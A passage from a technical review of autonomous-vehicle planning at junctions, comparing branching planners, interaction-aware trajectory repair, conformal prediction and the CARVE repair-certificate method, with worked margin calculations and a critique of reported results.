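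Da compared this branching planner with one that looks for a single trajectory clear of every reachable set. In the crossing test, another car approached at 10 m/s and either kept its speed or braked at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds. Neither planner had a collision, but the branching planner went first in 35.6% of runs and the other in 11.6%. When overtaking a slow vehicle that might change lanes, the branching planner always succeeded and the other never did. Merging into tightly spaced traffic was harder, with collision rates of 5% for the branching planner and 16% for the other.

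The other cars in these tests mostly followed scripts, so the gains came almost entirely from waiting to see what they did, not from influencing them. Da's comparison is also more favourable to the new method than it could have been, because it doesn't include the fail-safe method of Pek and colleagues. Like the new method, the fail-safe method doesn't need a clear path for the whole plan, only for the next short piece and a stop after it, which already makes it a simple form of branching.

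### Repair that takes the reaction into account

Most interactive planners have ignored traffic rules other than avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit. Esterle warns that a separate rule monitor would keep interrupting such planners and switching to a backup plan. Esterle instead built the rules into the planner, in one version by tracking them at every node of a search tree. Wang, Lin and Althoff (2024), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Repair in Compliance with Formalized Traffic Rules*, kept the monitor and extended the trajectory repair from Althoff's group with a model of how other drivers respond.

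They set up a Stackelberg game between the ego vehicle and each nearby car. On a road, a car ahead of the ego vehicle is its leader and a car behind is its follower. At an intersection, the car closer to the intersection leads. Leaders take no notice of the ego vehicle, and the software predicts them with a standard car-following model. Followers react, and the software predicts their reaction by minimising

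J = (1 − φ) · (follower's own cost) + φ · (ego vehicle's cost).

Each cost covers acceleration, deviation from the desired speed, closeness to other vehicles and distance left to the goal. The courtesy factor φ ranges from 0, for a driver who cares only about their own cost, to 1, for one who cares only about the ego vehicle's.

As in the older method, a SAT solver proposes a change, and the software searches for the latest moment at which a suitable manoeuvre still works. Unlike the older method, it predicts the followers' reactions anew for every starting time it tries. It then generates a set of trajectories from the latest workable moment, predicts the reaction to each, and has the monitor check each trajectory together with its predicted reaction. The software chooses the compliant trajectory with the lowest cost-function value. If no repair works, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

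Wang and colleagues demonstrate this in two scenarios. In the first, the ego vehicle is too close to a slow car, and another car is coming up in the left lane. The older repair method rejects a lane change and brakes. The new one changes lanes because it predicts the car on the left will slow down. In the second, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection where a car is coming from the right. The older method brakes, while the new one accelerates into the intersection because it predicts the other car will brake. The ego vehicle's cost falls by 54.6% and 93.6% in the two scenarios, respectively, and the other driver's rises by 45.5% and 17.7%.

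In the second result, the rule is "right before left", which gives the other car priority. The monitor approves the crossing because, in the predicted future, the car with priority slows down and is not endangered. Leadership in the game depends only on distance. In the junction example, the ego vehicle is 14 m from the conflict area and the other car is 40 m away, so the ego vehicle would lead regardless of which car had the right of way.

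The software starts with an estimate of 0.5 for φ and updates it from the other car's movements, using a filter adapted from Schwarting and colleagues' 2019 paper on social behaviour for autonomous vehicles. To test this, the researchers set the other driver's φ to 0.3. In the first scenario, the estimate had dropped to 0.33 after 1.7 seconds, and the ego vehicle broke off its lane change. At the intersection, it had dropped to 0.31 after 0.7 seconds, and the ego vehicle slowed and gave way.

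In a larger test, they varied φ from 0 to 1 and randomly shifted the starting positions and speeds. The new method repaired 97.2% of cases and the older one 91.6%, so the new method failed about a third as often. In many cases that both could repair, it also found a less cautious manoeuvre, especially when the other driver was courteous.

These are good results for the method, but the demonstrations were an easy test of the prediction. The other car chose its movements by minimising the same formula that the software used to predict them, so the software was wrong only about the value of φ. A real driver who is looking at a phone has no courtesy factor, and the filter would need time to detect the mismatch.

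### AutoAgent0: an admission check with a way to recover

The most extensive closed-loop results from 2026 come from a system with a much simpler forecast. *AutoAgent0* (2026), published in October, adds a supervisor to an existing driving network without retraining it. A separate detector describes the scene, and a verifier gives every proposed trajectory a score:

score = gates × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12.

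The gates set a trajectory's score to zero if a collision is predicted, or if the trajectory leaves the road or gets too close in time to a pedestrian. The verifier accepts a trajectory that scores at least 0.43 and passes further guards.

If the verifier admits none, a vision-language model (by default Anthropic's Opus 5) uses the camera images to pick one of fifteen recovery manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Software then generates versions of that manoeuvre with different distances and speeds and submits them to the same verifier. If the verifier rejects them all, the model receives the reasons and may choose again. If nothing passes, the car brakes. The braking doesn't have to pass the check, so it comes with less assurance than the other manoeuvres.

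The researchers added the components one at a time to a driving network called SparseDriveV2, on a benchmark of ordinary and unusual routes in the CARLA simulator:

| Setup | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking after a rejection | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a corrected description of the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
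| With recovery planning | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The second row is some of the clearest evidence on what happens when a verifier can reject a plan but not offer another. The verifier prevented most collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes than before because it could only brake after a rejection. Recovery planning gave the highest success rate but nearly tripled collisions compared with the row above, because a car that moves past an obstacle can hit something. The full system also helped two other networks, raising success from 32.0% to 69.0% for UniAD and from 85.0% to 90.3% for BridgeDrive. On a second, photorealistic benchmark, SparseDriveV2 rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the ride was less comfortable.

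None of this would yet work on a road, because the simulator pauses while the language model runs. Each recovery request took a median of 4.18 seconds, by which time the other car in the junction example would have arrived.

The verifier also barely accounts for right of way or for how drivers respond. It assumes that other vehicles will hold their current controls, and no term in its score covers priority. It checks for collisions with vehicles over the next 1.5 seconds, or over the ego vehicle's stopping time plus half a second if that is longer. At 7 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², that is about 2.3 seconds. The other car at the junction is 4 seconds away, so the score would allow the crossing that the one-second gap rule forbids. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test against another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass if no other guard stops it.

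### What a 90% forecast supports at the junction

Suppose a response model gives a 90% chance that the other car slows to 8.7 m/s or less if the ego vehicle keeps approaching at 7 m/s. The original crossing would then seem to satisfy the one-second gap with 90% probability. A designer who requires 85% would allow the crossing, and one who requires 95% would not.

But 8.7 m/s is enough only if the car slows down instantly. If it braked at 1 m/s², the margin would still be −0.1 seconds, so the planner needs a forecast of the arrival time.

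The remaining 10%, about a hundred in a thousand such crossings, includes very different outcomes. If the other driver keeps going at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle breaks the rule but hits nobody, but if the driver accelerates hard, the two cars could collide. The 90% figure does not measure how likely each of these outcomes is.

A branching plan can turn most of these cases into a delay. The ego vehicle can still stop before the conflict area if it starts to brake within 1.1 seconds, so it can approach and watch the other car before deciding. With a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds, it has one second of observations. A driver who began braking immediately at 1 m/s² would have slowed to 9.0 m/s, which is a visible change but not yet enough. If the driver stopped braking then, the car would arrive after 4.4 seconds and the margin would be −0.2 seconds. The ego vehicle therefore has to commit while part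 of the slowing is still only predicted. It would need another branch in which it accelerates and leaves the area early if the driver changes their mind.

Waiting may also change the forecast, because the 90% applies when the ego vehicle keeps approaching. A driver who sees it hesitate may decide to go first.

The predicted probability that a driver will yield may also be wrong. A model is calibrated if drivers slow down in about 90% of the cases in which it predicts 90%. A model can be calibrated on average and still be misleading at a given junction. If half of the drivers yield 98% of the time and the other half 82%, the average is 90%, but a planner that can't tell them apart takes a much larger risk with the second group. Calibration in one city may not carry over to another, or to the same city after drivers have learned that driverless cars will stop if nobody yields. CARVE claims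 to avoid this dependence on calibration by needing no prediction.

### Forecasts with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction is a good answer to some of these worries. It can measure a prediction model's errors and turn them into a guarantee, whatever the model's internal design, so the planner doesn't have to trust the model's own probabilities.

Lindemann and colleagues collect *k* recorded cases that the model has not seen, compute its error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability δ, they use the error in position ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as a bound. The error in a new case will be no larger than this bound with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones. With 99 recordings and δ = 0.1, the bound is the 90th smallest error.

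At the junction, the error could be the amount by which cars arrive earlier than the model predicted. Say the 90th smallest is 0.5 seconds. If the model predicts that the other car will slow down and arrive after 4.6 seconds, the planner has to allow for 4.1. The margin of the original crossing is then

4.1 − 3.6 − 1.0 = −0.5 seconds,

which is hardly better than if nobody had predicted any slowing. Speeding up to leave after 3.0 seconds passes with 0.1 seconds to spare.

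A guarantee for a whole trajectory needs more data. Lindemann and colleagues divide δ by the number of time steps, so for 20 steps the guarantee at each step has to hold with 99.5% probability. This requires at least 199 recordings; with fewer, the method returns an infinite error. They tested their planner in CARLA at an intersection full of pedestrians. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a variant of the method to build shields while the robot is moving, so a shield doesn't have to rely on worst-case assumptions either.

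However, Lindemann and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle's actions do not change how others behave. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives conservatively, but it is false for a car that crosses because it expects someone else to slow down. The guarantee therefore does not cover the situation that interactive planners are designed to handle.

Two papers from November 2025 try to close the gap. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) note that when a car starts to allow for prediction errors, it drives differently and other road users respond, so the measured errors are out of date. They therefore measure the errors again with the new controller and repeat until the error bound stops changing. This process converges if each change in the bound causes a smaller change in the next one. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, it improved success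 rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The guarantee they aim for applies to traffic as it behaves once the process has converged.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want every round to be safe, including the early ones. They start with a very large safety radius around the predicted path and reduce it step by step. Each new radius is

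r = q + β × (largest change in the ego vehicle's control inputs),

where *q* is the error measured under the old plan and β limits how far a change in the ego vehicle's inputs can shift the other person's path.

They tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecast that deliberately left out this reaction. The pedestrian's real path was meant to stay within the radius 90% of the time. With the correction it did, and the radius settled at about 0.78. With an error bound measured before the pedestrian reacted to the car, the radius was only 0.54, and the real path almost never stayed inside it. In a second test, with quadcopters, no method caused a collision. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly changed their behaviour.

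The pedestrian result shows how badly a sound statistical method can fail when people react. It is less clear whether the correction would work at a junction. It requires a known β, so a small change in the ego vehicle's driving must cause only a small change in the response. But a driver deciding whether to go first or wait may switch because of a very small change. β would then have to be so large that the ego vehicle would usually wait. Measuring the errors also took 1,000 runs of each version of the car's plan, which is easy in a simulator but would take a long time at a real junction.

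## Repair certificates: state which bounded change, by whom, would make the manoeuvre admissible

A prediction-based planner crosses the junction because the other driver will probably slow down. Yifan Wang of McGill University published CARVE (Certified Affordable Repair of Vetoed maneuvers via Envelopes) in June 2026. CARVE makes the same slowing a condition for crossing and records that condition in a repair certificate, without estimating how likely the slowing is.

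Wang accepts that a checker should veto the crossing at the junction. If a manoeuvre passes, CARVE returns an empty certificate. After a veto, it identifies the violated rule, called the binding rule, and looks for changes that would raise every margin to at least zero. Like other separate monitors, CARVE works with any planner.

### Operators, owners and grids

CARVE builds repairs from operators. An operator is one kind of tactical change, such as waiting, slowing down or yielding, and it always has an owner. The ego vehicle can carry out the operators it owns. An operator owned by another road user is in effect a request, because the ego vehicle cannot control what that road user does. Each owner also has the option of changing nothing.

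Operators come in a limited number of sizes. On a coarse grid, a car might be able to slow by 1, 2 or 3 m/s but not by 1.3. A joint repair picks one option for each owner, so the set of possible repairs, which Wang calls a lattice, is finite and a program can enumerate it.

The table gives the margin of the one-second gap, in seconds, for a small lattice at the junction, assuming that the other car changes speed instantly and the ego vehicle accelerates steadily from 7 m/s.

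| Ego vehicle | Other car keeps 10 m/s | Slows by 1 m/s | Slows by 2 m/s | Slows by 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves after 3.6 s, as planned | −0.60 | −0.16 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| Leaves after 3.3 s | −0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| Leaves after 3.0 s | 0.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.71 |

Nine of the twelve combinations cure the violation. The ego vehicle could also stop and let the other car go first.

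The familiar answer of 8.7 m/s is missing from the table because it needs a reduction of 1.3 m/s, which is not on the grid. The smallest reduction on the grid that works by itself is 2 m/s, more than the situation requires. *CARVE-Q* (Wang, dated 2027 but released in June 2026), a follow-up, argues that a coarse grid is at least safe because the checker recomputes every margin for the exact repair it is about to accept. Rounding can therefore make the checker miss a good repair, but not accept a bad one.

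### What a repair costs

When several repairs work, CARVE prefers the one with the lowest cost. In the notation of *CARVE-Q*, the cost is

Φ(x, s) = ρ_ego(x, s) + Σ_j w(π_j) ρ_j(x, s),

where *x* is the repair and *s* the scene. Each ρ is a penalty for one owner's change, such as the delay or the total deceleration it involves. π_j is the priority of road user *j*, and the weight *w* makes it expensive to shift a burden onto someone who shouldn't carry it.

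Suppose each penalty is the change in speed, in m/s. The ego vehicle's penalty is then 1.27 for accelerating to leave after 3.3 seconds, 2.8 for accelerating to leave after 3.0 seconds, and 7 for stopping. If the other driver's weight is 1, the total penalty is 2.0 for requesting that the other driver change speed by 2 m/s, 2.27 for a shared change, and 2.8 for the ego vehicle speeding up alone, so the request has the lowest penalty. If the weight is 2, the penalties are 4.0, 3.27 and 2.8, and the ego vehicle speeds up alone.

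The formula does not require the ego vehicle to try its own options first. The vehicle could have solved this problem alone under either weight, but the designer's choice of weight determined whether it would impose on another road user.

### The cooperation envelope

A low cost is not enough to justify a request. Wang also caps each request with a cooperation envelope, the largest speed reduction that the ego vehicle may ask of a particular road user:

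0 ≤ Δ_j ≤ B_j(s), with B_j(s) = β(π_j) · α_j(s).

Δ_j is the requested reduction. α_j is a physical limit, the smaller of the car's current speed and its maximum braking multiplied by 5 seconds. The factor β depends on right of way. Wang sets it to 0 for a road user with priority, 0.5 for one with an equal duty to give way, and 0.8 for one that must yield to the ego vehicle.

We assume the other car at the junction can brake at 3 m/s². It could lose 15 m/s in five seconds, but it is travelling at only 10 m/s, so α is 10 m/s.

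| Status of the other driver | β | Largest request | Slowest speed CARVE could request | Request for 1.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has priority | 0 | 0 m/s | 10 m/s | Refused |
| Has an equal duty | 0.5 | 5 m/s | 5 m/s | Allowed |
| Has to yield | 0.8 | 8 m/s | 2 m/s | Allowed |

The request passes easily in the last two cases, as does the slightly larger request for 1.6 m/s needed if the other driver brakes gently. If the other car has priority, CARVE can't certify a request of any size, so the ego vehicle has to speed up or wait.

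When the ego vehicle would violate the German priority rule IN4 towards another car, that car has priority, so β is 0 and CARVE can't request any change from its driver. CARVE can then repair the violation only by changing the ego vehicle's own plan, as Lin and colleagues do. Requests to other drivers can help only with rules that also protect drivers without priority, such as a designer's rule requiring a one-second gap to every car.

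### How small is a small accommodation?

The envelope does not keep the requests small, although Wang presents them as small accommodations. The figures below are calculated from Wang's definitions; Wang does not report them.

With braking of 3 m/s², α equals the car's entire speed whenever the car is doing less than 15 m/s (54 km/h), as it nearly always is in a town. The envelope therefore allows asking a driver with an equal duty to halve their speed, or a driver who has to yield to cut it by four fifths. At the junction, a car that slows to 5 m/s arrives after 8.0 seconds, so the ego vehicle could take 7.0 seconds to clear the area. A car that slows to 2 m/s arrives after 20 seconds, so the ego vehicle could take 19. If "maximum braking" means an emergency stop at 8 m/s², α equals the car's entire speed up to 144 km/h.

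Only the search for the repair with the lowest penalty keeps the requests small. It selects 2 m/s over 3 m/s because both work and 2 m/s has the lower penalty. If the ego vehicle were a slow lorry that needed 7 seconds to clear the junction, the smallest request that works would be 5 m/s, and CARVE could certify it between drivers with equal duties unless waiting had a lower penalty.

Under Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), an automated car changing lanes must aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all. Where traffic makes some slowing necessary, the car may not force the other vehicle to brake harder than 3.0 m/s². The limit for an emergency lane change is 3.7 m/s².

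That makes 3 m/s² a reasonable value to use in α. But the regulation limits how hard the other driver brakes, while the envelope limits how much speed that driver loses in total. Losing 1.3 m/s in 0.3 seconds requires braking harder than 4 m/s², which the envelope would allow and a junction version of the UN rule would forbid. A designer could apply both limits or shorten the five seconds. With one second, α would be 3 m/s and the largest requests would be 1.5 and 2.4 m/s, which would still allow the request for 1.3 m/s but rule out a request that a driver halve their speed.

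### Greedy and exact search

CARVE has two ways of searching the lattice. The greedy version builds a repair step by step, taking the option that looks best at each step. The exact version uses branch and bound to find the lowest-cost repair on the grid. It discards a partial repair as soon as a lower bound on its final cost exceeds the cost of the best complete repair found so far. For example, once it has found a repair with a cost of 2.0, it can skip every combination in which the ego vehicle stops, because stopping alone has a cost of 7.

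A greedy search can return a valid repair that involves another driver even when the lowest-penalty repair changes only the ego vehicle's speed. Take a weight of 1.7 and a search that always chooses the step that gains the most seconds per unit of penalty. Slowing the other car by 1 m/s gains 0.44 seconds for a penalty of 1.7, a slightly better ratio than the ego vehicle's first step, which gains 0.3 seconds for 1.27. The search therefore starts with the other car. Unless it can undo that step, the lowest total penalty it can reach is 2.97, compared with 2.8 for speeding up the ego vehicle alone.

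On a laptop, Wang's greedy search took a median of 1.76 milliseconds, with a 99th percentile of 2.99, and the exact search took a median of 2.67 milliseconds, with a 99th percentile of 11.61. Wang uses the exact search to audit the greedy one. But both fit easily into a planning cycle of 0.2 seconds, and Wang designed the current lattice for only one to three conflicting road users, so there seems to be little reason not to run the exact search every time.

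### The six fields

The finished certificate has six fields, which Wang writes as (κ, h*, x*, ρ_ego, {ρ_j}, A_fb). For the junction, we assume that the other driver has an equal duty to give way and a weight of 1, and that sizes come from the grid above.

| Field | Entry at the junction |
|---|---|
| Category, κ | Elicited, meaning that the repair consists of a request |
| Binding rule, h* | One-second gap, violated by 0.6 s |
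| Selected repair, x* | Other car slows by 2 m/s, within a limit of 5 m/s |
| Ego vehicle's cost, ρ_ego | 0 |
| Other road users' costs, {ρ_j} | 2.0 |
| Fallback, A_fb | Stop before the conflict area, braking within 1.1 s |

Other repairs are "ego-only" if the ego vehicle makes the whole change, or "joint" if both parties make part of it. If nothing on the grid stays within the limits, CARVE issues a refusal.

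Another program with the same scene data can check the entries by arithmetic. At 8 m/s the other car needs 5.0 seconds, which leaves a margin of 5.0 − 3.6 − 1.0 = 0.4 seconds, and 2 is less than 5. No field specifies how the request reaches the other driver, who may never learn of it.

Wang's two papers differ on whether a certificate needs a fallback. In CARVE, a certificate can pass without one, and in Wang's replays of recorded traffic only 204 of the 574 certificates that relied on another driver had an ego-only fallback. Without one, the ego vehicle has to keep monitoring the other car and obtain a new certificate before it commits. *CARVE-Q* makes a valid fallback a condition of acceptance. This is the better rule, because without a fallback the ego vehicle may discover too late to stop that the other driver isn't slowing.

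Even a valid fallback soon expires. If the other driver takes a second to react, the ego vehicle has only 0.1 of the 1.1 seconds left to notice the slowing, and it will usually have to brake. If the two cars had been farther from the junction, the same certificate would have left time for the other driver to slow and for the ego vehicle to notice.

### Five theorems

Wang proves five properties of these certificates, taking as given the finite lattice and the designer's declared rules, margins and priorities.

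The first is soundness, which means that if CARVE accepts a certificate, the selected repair brings every declared hard-rule margin to zero or more and keeps every request inside its envelope. This follows almost directly, because CARVE tests exactly these conditions before it accepts. The proof does not cover margins computed from a wrong position or speed.

Right-of-way respect means that no accepted certificate contains a request to a priority agent. This restates β = 0 for priority agents, since any positive request exceeds a limit of zero. The theorem does not establish whether the law also requires a limit of zero. It also does not protect a priority driver whom the map data wrongly label as having to yield.

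The third property, minimality, holds only for the exact search, which returns the lowest-cost repair in the lattice provided that its cost estimates never exceed the true costs. A lower-cost repair may lie between two grid points, as at the junction, where 1.3 m/s would have been enough. The first two properties follow from the definitions, but minimality also needs the standard branch-and-bound argument.

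The fallback theorem applies to certificates that contain an ego-only fallback, which the ego vehicle can carry out whatever the other driver does. If a request fails, the ego vehicle still has a safe option. The theorem again nearly restates the definition, and it assumes that the ego vehicle acts while the fallback is still physically possible.

The last theorem gives conditions for what Wang calls blame consistency, which means that when road users have different duties to give way, the certificate's split of responsibility follows the order of those duties. The theorem does not cover two drivers with equal duties.

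An outsider can easily confirm properties that hold by construction, which is an advantage in a safety component. But these properties don't establish that 0.5 is the right factor or that five seconds is the right horizon, and most possible objections to CARVE concern those numbers.

### If the other driver does not comply

A certificate states a conditional, for example that the crossing satisfies the gap rule if the other car slows by 2 m/s. It does not assert that the other driver will comply. Wang calls CARVE prediction-free because it does not predict the driver's response, but the margin still depends on a constant-speed forecast of the other car's arrival. If that car is already speeding up, slowing by 2 m/s may not be enough. Wang also makes no guarantee about undeclared rules and leaves dense traffic to future work.

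*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier protocol that assumes compliance. In the paper's simulations, every vehicle follows the same procedure and can see what its neighbours intend to do. A car that wants to change lanes may send a conflict request to a nearby car heading the same way, but only if that car is level with it or behind it, because a car ahead has precedence. A token count then helps decide which car goes first.

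The protocol also forbids requests that could not make the lane change safe. Before asking, a car checks whether the change would be unsafe even if the other car braked as hard as it could. If so, it sets a "maximum-yielding-not-enough" flag and may not send the request. Every car also keeps a backup plan of braking at the maximum rate until it stops. The flag partly serves the same purpose as CARVE's α, and the order of precedence partly serves the same purpose as β.

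Cai and colleagues prove that nobody collides under this protocol and that everyone eventually makes progress when traffic is sparse. CARVE does not guarantee progress. Human drivers have not agreed to a protocol, and if they ignore a certified request, the ego vehicle keeps waiting at the junction.

### Separating the search from the check

Runtime certificates for driverless cars also predate CARVE. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. The car's main software, however complex, assembles evidence that its next action is safe, and a small monitor only checks that evidence. Engineers therefore need to verify only the monitor, as with a shield.

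For example, the main software shows that the road ahead is clear by selecting a set of lidar points. Each point is evidence that nothing blocks the straight line from the sensor to whatever reflected the beam. If the lines cover the path densely enough, the path can't contain an obstacle above a certain size. In snow, the main software leaves out the reflections from snowflakes, which a simple monitor could not tell apart from real obstacles. The main software can't invent points, because the sensor signs its data.

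The certificate of Jackson and colleagues supports an action that the car is about to take. If the monitor rejects the certificate, it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one, but the certificate contains no repair. CARVE supplies a repair but no signed evidence. Its six fields contain no sensor data, so whoever checks them has to trust the values of 40 m and 10 m/s.

In *CARVE-Q*, Wang also separates finding a repair from checking it. Any method may propose a repair, including random guessing or a faulty program. A conventional, deterministic verifier then recomputes the margins, envelopes, costs and fallback, and only this verifier can issue the certificate. A bad proposal can waste time or lead to a needless refusal, but it can't produce an unsound certificate as long as the verifier works.

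The method that Wang proposes for the search is a quantum algorithm. The motive is that joint repairs multiply. If owner *j* has |A_j| options, the lattice contains

M = |A₁| × |A₂| × … × |A_n|

repairs. Eight owners with four options each give 65,536, and ten give 1,048,576. If a program knows nothing about the verifier except its answers, the cheapest repair could be anywhere, and an exact conventional search may have to try nearly all of them.

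Dürr and Høyer (1996), in *A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum*, showed that a quantum computer can find the minimum of M entries in a number of steps proportional to √M. Their algorithm picks an entry at random, uses Grover's quantum search to find one with a lower value, and then searches again for a value lower than that one. After 22.5√M + 1.4(log₂ M)² steps, it has found the minimum with probability at least one half, and further runs increase that probability.

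Wang simulated this quantum search on an ordinary computer, without noise. For 65,536 repairs it needed about 434 calls to the verifier on average, and every repair it returned passed the conventional check. At each stage, however, the simulation used the exact number of repairs that were better than the current one, which a real search would not have. The bound of Dürr and Høyer allows about 6,100 steps for a lattice of this size. For the ego vehicle and three other cars with four options each, it allows about 450, while checking every repair takes 256. A quantum search with only that guarantee would have no advantage at the scale for which Wang designed CARVE.

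Wang's argument also relies heavily on the assumption that the program knows nothing about the verifier. On small problems with their structure intact, where slowing by 1 m/s is adjacent to slowing by 2 m/s, Wang found that ordinary local search reached the exact optimum in 96.67% of cases. When Wang scrambled the labels to destroy that structure, local search never found the optimum with five or more agents. Wang argues that a cautious designer should not count on any structure, because rulebooks change and some future shields will be proprietary. That argument fits poorly with CARVE, which declares its rules and margins so that others can inspect them.

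Wang does not claim a speed-up on actual hardware and recommends conventional solvers wherever the structure is known. The circuit that represents the verifier would need 1,104 error-corrected qubits for ten agents. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026), a paper on a quantum algorithm for chemistry, cites earlier work suggesting that a modest error-corrected quantum computer is unlikely to gain useful time from square-root savings, because error correction can add more time than the search saves.

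## May a manoeuvre depend on what another driver does?

A car cannot cross a junction without relying on other drivers to some extent. Set-based prediction assumes that an oncoming car will stay out of the wrong lane, and the safety proof of RSS assumes that other drivers act responsibly. The dispute is over whether a manoeuvre may rely on another driver to do more than the law requires, such as slowing down for a car that doesn't have right of way.

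Shields and reachability methods don't let a manoeuvre depend on what another driver does, so the ego vehicle sometimes waits at junctions that human drivers would have crossed. Prediction-based planners allow the crossing if the other driver is likely enough to slow down. Wang's CARVE lets a manoeuvre depend on a bounded request to another driver, however likely that driver is to comply, as long as the ego vehicle watches for the response and never assumes it.

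Wang's experiments are an attempt to measure how many needless waits such requests could avoid.

### 589 conflicts from recorded traffic

Wang took the test cases from INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic that concentrates on situations in which drivers compete or cooperate for space. In each case, one of the recorded cars plays the ego vehicle. Wang kept an episode if it met four conditions:

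- The paths of the ego vehicle and another road user conflicted near a point where lanes meet on the map.
- A hard gap rule vetoed the ego vehicle's manoeuvre at the start of the episode.
- The human drivers resolved the conflict later in the recording.
- The recorded tracks were complete and the drivers' intentions were clear.

This left 589 episodes from 11 locations. CARVE has no learned parameters, so Wang did not need to reserve any episodes for training.

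| Method | Manoeuvres accepted | False vetoes recovered | Episodes with a request to a priority agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto only | 0 | – | 0 |
| Ego-only repair | 211 (35.82%) | – | 0 |
| CARVE | 581 (98.64%) | 370 of 378 (97.88%) | 0 |
| CARVE without the right-of-way factor β | 589 (100%) | 378 of 378 (100%) | 14 |

The 378 false vetoes are the episodes that ego-only repair could not fix. Ego-only repair used the same rules, costs, grids and search as CARVE; the only difference was that it had no operators for other road users. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the 370 extra acceptances come from involving other drivers, not from a better search.

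Removing β lets CARVE accept the eight episodes it otherwise refuses, but it then makes requests of priority agents in 14 episodes. At least six of those 14 must have had another repair that required no request to the priority agent, because the full version refused only eight episodes. The exact values of β for drivers without priority matter less. Stricter values lowered the recovery rate to 95.50%, or 361 episodes, and more generous values left it unchanged.

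Wang also constructed 400 cases that CARVE should refuse. In 200, no repair could prevent a collision, and in the other 200, the only repair required a priority agent to slow down. CARVE vetoed all 400. The second group mainly checks that the program applies β = 0 as defined.

The same caution applies to the split of responsibility. It was in the right order in all 574 certificates that involved another road user, but an order needs at least two other road users, and only 47 scenes had more than one in conflict with the ego vehicle. Those scenes produced 24 real comparisons. Wang ran another 2,304 comparisons on synthetic scenes, and CARVE passed all of them.

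### What a recovered veto means

CARVE recovers a false veto when it finds an allowable repair in an episode that the human drivers resolved, even if they did nothing like what the certificate would have requested. Wang compared the certificates' repairs with the drivers' actions and found the same broad type of repair in 359 of the 581 accepted episodes, but the same type and size in only 164. In Wang's follow-up, *CARVE-Q*, an additional verification layer raised the share that matched in both type and size from 28.23% to 41.82% without changing the recovery rate.

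Wang's explanation is that people often choose larger, later or more comfortable manoeuvres than the smallest one that works. This accounts for differences in size, but less well for the 222 episodes in which the type of repair differed. In some of these, the driver of the ego vehicle may have waited longer than CARVE's effort budget allows. The veto would then have been correct, and the conflict would have ended as it would have under a cautious checker.

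Where the recordings allowed it, Wang also measured how much the other driver slowed down. The response was within the cooperation envelope in 66.2% of cases. Wang attributes the failures to drivers who slowed by more than the envelope allows. In town traffic the envelope usually allows a request that the other driver halve their speed, so these drivers slowed far more than a small accommodation would require.

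The result is also limited because Wang kept only conflicts that people resolved, which excludes any that ended in a collision or a standoff. The 98.64% is therefore not the share of vetoes in ordinary traffic that a request would resolve. The test also cannot show how often a certified request would fail. CARVE bases its decision on positions, speeds and right-of-way labels at the time of the veto, so it would have accepted the same 581 manoeuvres even if every other driver had then sped up.

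The replay is also open-loop, so CARVE's decisions don't affect what happens next. The recorded drivers were responding to a human in the ego vehicle's place, who may have edged forward or made eye contact. Wang acknowledges this and calls open-loop replay the appropriate first test of the certificate logic, which seems fair.

A more important gap is that Wang's comparison includes no set-based prediction method that takes the other driver's duty to yield into account. When that duty applies, such a method can accept the original crossing without any request, so some of the 370 recoveries may be cases in which the ego vehicle could have relied on the law alone.

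### Why 370 certificates have no fallback

Of the 581 accepted certificates, 563 consist entirely of requests to other road users, 11 are joint and 7 are ego-only. The ego vehicle could have repaired 211 of the episodes alone, but in 204 of these CARVE assigned at least part of the repair to other road users.

The greedy search is only part of the cause. For the exact search, Wang reports that 33.93% of the certificates involving another road user have an ego-only fallback. That figure fits 190 out of 560, which would mean 21 ego-only certificates instead of 7. Even the lowest-cost repair usually involved another driver, so the main cause is the costs that Wang assigned.

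The 204 episodes reappear in the fallback count. Among the 574 certificates that depend on another road user, exactly 204 have an ego-only fallback, which leaves

574 − 204 = 370

without one. This is also the number of recovered false vetoes, and the match follows from the definitions. A fallback in CARVE is a repair that the ego vehicle can carry out alone, taken from the same grid and within the same budget. A false veto is an episode in which no such repair exists. A recovered false veto can therefore never have a fallback in the lattice.

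The most serious weakness in the evidence is that every recovery that puts CARVE ahead of ego-only repair is a certificate without a fallback, and Wang's fallback theorem covers none of them.

The ego vehicle would not necessarily have been stranded in all 370. The lattice contains only a few sizes of each change, and the ego vehicle's effort budget excludes some of those, so a real car might have been able to brake harder or wait longer. Wang does not report how many of the 370 left enough room to stop.

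The verifier in *CARVE-Q* accepts a certificate only if it has a valid fallback, yet Wang reports the same 97.88% recovery rate on the same 589 episodes as in CARVE. If "fallback" had the same meaning as in CARVE, the recovery rate would have to be zero. Either the replay did not apply the new condition, or "fallback" has a broader meaning in *CARVE-Q*. The paper gives some support for the second explanation, since it lists a safe stop and a wait as examples of a fallback and doesn't require them to come from the ego-only repairs that CARVE counted. But *CARVE-Q* includes no count of fallbacks. It would be useful to know how many of the 370 certificates left the ego vehicle able to stop before the conflict area.

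### Watching before committing

Without a fallback, the ego vehicle can rely only on monitoring the other car, and how much this helps depends on how early the other driver reacts.

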